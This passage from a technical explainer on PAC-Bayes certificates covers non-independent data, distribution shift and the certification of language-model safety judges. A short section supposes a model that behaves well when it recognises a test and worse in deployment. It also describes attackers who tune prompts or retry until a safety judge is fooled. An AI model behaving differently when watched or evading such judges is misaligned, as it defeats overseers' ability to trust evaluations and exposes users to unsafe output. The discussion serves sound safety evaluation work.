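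The largest sample that Lamb and colleagues used for their safety judges has a similar structure. It is the training split of BeaverTails, and *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that the full dataset of 333,963 labelled pairs contains 99,734 unique pairs and 16,851 unique prompts, so each prompt appears about 20 times on average. For a judge that has an 80-bit adapter and gets 16% of the sample wrong, the ceiling on the error rate is 16.8% if all 300,567 training examples count separately, and at least 19.6% if each prompt counts once. The looser certificate would still be useful.

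### Dependency graphs

Clusters are sometimes hard to separate. On a production line, each photograph may resemble the few before and after it, with no natural place to cut. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, handle such cases with a graph that has one point per example and a line between any two examples that depend on each other. They colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each colour then marks a set of independent examples, to which the ordinary argument applies, and averaging over the colours gives

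kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (χ/m) · [KL(Q,P) + ln((m + χ)/(δχ))]

Here χ is the *fractional chromatic number*, which is at most the number of colours needed. For 500 clusters of 20, χ is 20, so m/χ is 500 and the ceiling in the adapter example is 25.0%. This exceeds 24.6% only because the bound uses an older confidence term. If photographs on the production line depend on each other only when they are fewer than ten positions apart, ten colours are enough, and 10,000 photographs count as at least 1,000.

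The method works poorly when clusters differ greatly in size. If 9,000 of 10,000 photographs are independent and the other 1,000 all show one part, χ is 1,000 and the whole sample counts as ten examples. Counting each part as one example would give 9,001. In text, every word may depend on all the earlier ones, so the graph joins every pair of words within a document.

### Martingale bounds

Another repair keeps every example but changes what the certificate covers. It subtracts from the loss on each example the loss expected given all the earlier examples. These differences can depend on earlier examples, but their running total has no tendency to rise or fall. Such a total is called a *martingale*, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it strays, much as Hoeffding's does for independent examples. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) extended PAC-Bayes bounds to this setting in *PAC-Bayesian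 Inequalities for Martingales*, with reinforcement learning as one intended use.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, applied the idea to next-token prediction. For a model h stored in a compressed file, with a prior P(h) that favours short files, their bound is

average expected loss in the contexts seen ≤ average loss on the sample + Δ√([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)]/(2m))

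where m is the number of *tokens* and Δ measures the range of the loss. Their dataset, Amber, has 1.2 trillion tokens, so even enormous files give finite answers. For LLaMA2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed to two bits per parameter, the ceiling on the share of next tokens it fails to rank first was 58.3%. For the version with 7 billion parameters, it was 47.5%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. Because the file contains the entire model, there is no frozen part that could have memorised the sample.

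The phrase "in the contexts seen" limits the bound to new next tokens drawn for contexts already in the sample. Lotfi and colleagues state plainly that the bound doesn't cover new contexts.

The identical photographs show how large the difference can be. Arrange them in a sequence, part by part. After the first picture of a part, the other 19 are fully determined, so their expected losses are just their actual losses. If the network has a true error of 25% on new parts but gets only 5% of these 500 wrong, the quantity that a martingale bound limits is

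(500 × 25% + 9,500 × 5%) / 10,000 = 6%

A ceiling of 8% would then be correct for that quantity, even though the network gets a quarter of new parts wrong.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that text is much less predictable than this. Many words have synonyms, and almost anything can start a new sentence, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens by memorising the ones it saw. They estimated the certified quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it had correlations of 97.9% and 99.1% with two measures of performance on other datasets. This is encouraging, but almost any sensible measure would probably correlate strongly with performance across a few related models of increasing size.

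The narrower guarantee is the right one for some tasks. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and change particular amino acids, so they are making new choices within contexts they already have. For a 94-million-parameter model of antibody sequences, the upper bound on the next-token error was 19.4%.

For an agent, a step-level martingale bound would cover only new outcomes in the situations that the sampled runs reached. New runs may reach other situations, and a company that wants the bound to cover those has to use the number of runs, rather than steps, as its sample size.

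Ordinary bounds also require a sample size fixed in advance. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) lists *time-uniform* versions, which hold at every sample size at once, so engineers can keep adding examples and stop when they like. One is by Haddouche and Guedj. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that their setting lets each example depend on all the earlier ones in any way. Online PAC-Bayes bounds also let the prior change, provided each change uses only past examples. But these bounds limit the average expected loss over steps already taken, so if the photographs are slowly changing, next month's error may be higher.

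### A different distribution

Let D be the distribution that produced the certification sample and D′ the one that deployment draws from. For a given Q, each labelled photograph z has an expected loss ℓ(z) between 0 and 1, and the two true risks differ by

R′(Q) − R(Q) = Σ [D′(z) − D(z)] · ℓ(z)

The sum is largest if the network is always wrong on photographs that have become more common and always right on the rest. It then equals the *total variation distance* between D and D′, the total probability that has moved from some photographs to others. Therefore

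true risk in deployment ≤ certified risk + total variation distance

If the distance is 10 percentage points, the 13.5% ceiling for the machine-parts network becomes 23.5%, at the same 94% confidence.

Knowing more about how deployment differs from the sample gives a tighter bound. If 90% of the photographs still come from the old distribution and 10% come from a new factory, the worst-case error is 0.9 × 13.5% + 10%, or about 22%. If the engineers know only that no kind of photograph has become more than twice as common, the error is at most twice 13.5%, or 27%.

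The distance is rarely known. It covers labels as well as images, so it changes if the company adopts a stricter definition of "defective". It also counts differences that don't affect the network. If a new camera adds a faint mark to every image, no photograph from D′ could have come from D, so the distance is 100 points even if the mark doesn't change the network's output.

The engineers also cannot measure this distance well from samples. If they train a second classifier to tell old photographs from new ones, and it is right 60% of the time on an even mixture, the distance is at least 20 points. But they need an upper limit, and a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

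### What domain adaptation adds

PAC-Bayes domain adaptation looks for a measure of change that reflects the networks in Q. With two classes, draw two networks from Q and let *e* be the probability that both are wrong about a photograph and *d* the probability that they disagree. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

R(Q) = e + d/2

The engineers can measure *d* on unlabelled photographs from deployment. *A new PAC-Bayesian perspective on domain adaptation*, which Alquier cites, builds on this split. It bounds the shared error *e* in deployment using the shared error on the original distribution, a measure of how much more common each kind of input is in deployment, and a term for inputs that the original distribution never produces.

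This is better than total variation when new conditions make the sampled networks disagree, but *e* remains a problem. If every network drawn from Q classifies a new type of crack as a harmless scratch, there is no disagreement, and the error can't be detected without labels. Tight certificates often come from a Q with little noise, whose networks agree almost everywhere. For a single network without noise, *d* is always zero, so the split doesn't help.

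### The stated limits of language-model certificates

Lamb and colleagues' certificates hold only while the mix of user prompts, the system prompt, the decoding settings and the generator (the model whose responses the judge checks) stay the same. If any of these changes, the company must compute a new certificate using labelled examples from the new distribution.

This limits the published numbers quite severely. The BeaverTails responses came from Alpaca-7B and the Aegis responses from Mistral-7B-v0.1, both released in 2023. A company that uses one of these judges to check a current model has no certificate for that use. The Egida responses came from ten open models, and the certified error ceiling of 36% applies to the mixture of all ten. If each model supplied an equal share of the responses, a judge could be wrong about every response from one model and right about the rest, and its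 average error would be only 10%.

Zhu and colleagues likewise say that their floors fail when the domain changes, unless labelled data from the new domain are available. Their theory also excludes live tools whose behaviour changes between training and deployment.

For a new distribution with m′ labelled prompts and n′ answers to each, they prove that accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

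(1 + 1/√n′) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2m′))

The length of the adapter file no longer enters the bound, because this is a held-out test: the engineers must choose the adapter without looking at the new prompts. With 4,096 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the subtraction is 2.4 points. For the machine-parts network, 500 independently chosen and labelled photographs from the new factory would also provide a held-out test. If the network got 25 wrong, the Chernoff bound would give an error ceiling of 7.8%, far more useful than a 23.5% ceiling based on a guessed distance.

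### Measured changes outside the sample

Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three domains. In nine of the twelve combinations, the lower bound on the student's accuracy was above the original model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics transferred best, and its lower bound on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. The student trained on database queries had a lower bound on mathematics about four points below the original model's accuracy. On database queries, no student trained on another domain had a lower bound above 13%. Certificates from the training domain did not predict which students would transfer well.

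Adding harmless text to a prompt is a much smaller change, but it can also alter a safety judge's verdict. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied judges in systems that look up documents and add them to the user's prompt. They added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and checked whether the verdict changed. Averaged over five judges, 10.9% of verdicts on queries changed (range 3% to 24%), and 72% of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Verdicts on responses changed 8.4% of the time. Even one passage caused much of the instability.

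Llama Guard 3 8B, one of the models that Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned, was among the five models tested. It was the least stable of the three Llama Guard models at judging responses. The test used the model without that fine-tuning, so the certified version could be more or less stable.

Total variation gives no useful limit here because every prompt now contains passages that it lacked before, which makes the distance 100 points. Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement argument does give one if the passages don't change the right answer and the engineers compare the judge's verdicts on the *same* example with and without them. If the judge's ceiling was 17% and the passages changed 8.4% of its verdicts, the new ceiling would be about 25%, plus a small allowance for estimating the share of changed verdicts. The engineers would need to measure that share on unlabelled draws from the certified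 distribution, not only on harmful queries.

### Models that recognise tests, and attackers

A model may behave differently on inputs that it classifies as tests. Suppose its error rate is 2% on those inputs and 40% on the rest. If it classifies 90% of test inputs and 5% of deployment inputs as tests, its error rate is 5.8% in testing and about 38% in deployment. A certificate or held-out bound computed on the test inputs would badly understate the deployment error.

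A mismatch between deployment and the certification sample is a form of distribution shift. If the certification inputs are random draws from real use, the model cannot use them to tell tests from deployment, and any rule it follows affects both equally. Engineers can therefore protect a certificate by letting the model answer real requests and labelling a random selection afterwards. Everything the model can observe during certification has to match deployment, including the system prompt, the tools and the apparent date. The same applies to a model that generates responses for a safety judge. If that model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the judge's sample will lack the responses the judge most needs to catch.

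Lamb and colleagues point out that Egida consists of attempts to get around models' safety training, and the certificates cover attacks of that kind in the proportions sampled. But an attacker who studies the judge and keeps adjusting a prompt until it fools the judge creates a new distribution concentrated on the judge's mistakes, where any judge with a nonzero error rate could be wrong every time.

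Repeated attempts are dangerous even without such adjustments. If a judge independently misses each unsafe response with probability 17%, an attacker who obtains five of them has a 61% chance of getting at least one past it.

### Very large dropout

Dropout might make a network less sensitive to such changes. In *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) fine-tuned pre-trained image networks with drop rates of around 90% on the last hidden layer, and reported better accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images than from ensembles or averaged weights. A plausible reason is that when most features are missing on every pass, the network can't rely on just a few and has to use many overlapping ones, some of which may still work when conditions change.

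*Bi-Drop* (2023) gives related evidence for language tasks. It uses dropout to form smaller networks during fine-tuning, then uses them to choose which weights to update. Models trained this way on two natural language inference datasets kept more of their accuracy on data from other domains. A high drop rate may suit adapters less well. *FedLoDrop* (2025), which studies adapters with dropout, warns that an excessive rate leaves too few trainable parameters and reduces the adapter's expressive power.

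These measurements cover only shifts that researchers selected, so they can't limit the error on an untested shift. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't measure this robustness either. If the machine-parts engineers raised the drop rate from 0.1 to 0.9 in both P and Q, and the measured error somehow stayed at 5%, the divergence would fall from 180 to 20 nats and the ceiling from 13.5% to 7.9%. That ceiling would apply only to the old distribution. The total variation distance depends only on the photographs, so a 10-point shift would still add 10 points to the ceiling. Very large dropout is worth trying when engineers expect a shift, but they need labelled examples from the new conditions to certify the benefit.

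### Rare and severe failures

The average error rate doesn't show which parts the network gets wrong or how serious the errors are. Even if the rate is at most 13.5%, the network could be wrong about every part from a supplier that provides a tenth of the parts. A missed crack in a brake component also counts the same as a false alarm about a scratch.

The engineers can certify a different loss, which is 1 for a missed crack and 0 otherwise. This requires far more data, because the acceptable rate is far lower. If a fixed network makes no such errors on m held-out examples, the binomial upper bound at 95% confidence is the q for which (1 − q)^m = 0.05, or roughly 3/m. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 examples if the network makes no errors, and about 47,000 if it makes one.

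A PAC-Bayes certificate with no observed errors requires m ≥ [KL(Q,P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/(−ln(1 − q)). The table gives approximate sample sizes, uncorrected for random draws, for a held-out test, the 80-bit adapter (63 nats) and the noisy machine-parts network (180 nats).

| Rate to certify | Held-out test | 63 nats | 180 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7,100 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 72,000 | 190,000 |
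| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 740,000 | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 76 million | 193 million |

All these examples must be independent. Thirty thousand turns from 1,500 conversations would not be enough for the third row.

Collecting the dangerous cases directly takes far fewer examples. Suppose one part in 1,000 has a crack. A random sample of 30,000 parts contains only about 30 cracked ones, and even if the network finds them all, it could still miss up to 9.5% of cracks. If the company instead gathers 3,000 cracked parts and the network finds every crack, it would miss at most 0.1% of cracks, or one in every million parts. Reaching the same limit with a random sample would take 3 million parts. However, the company has to know how common cracks are, and the ones it gathers must resemble those that will occur in use. Cracks made in a workshop for the test may be easier to see.
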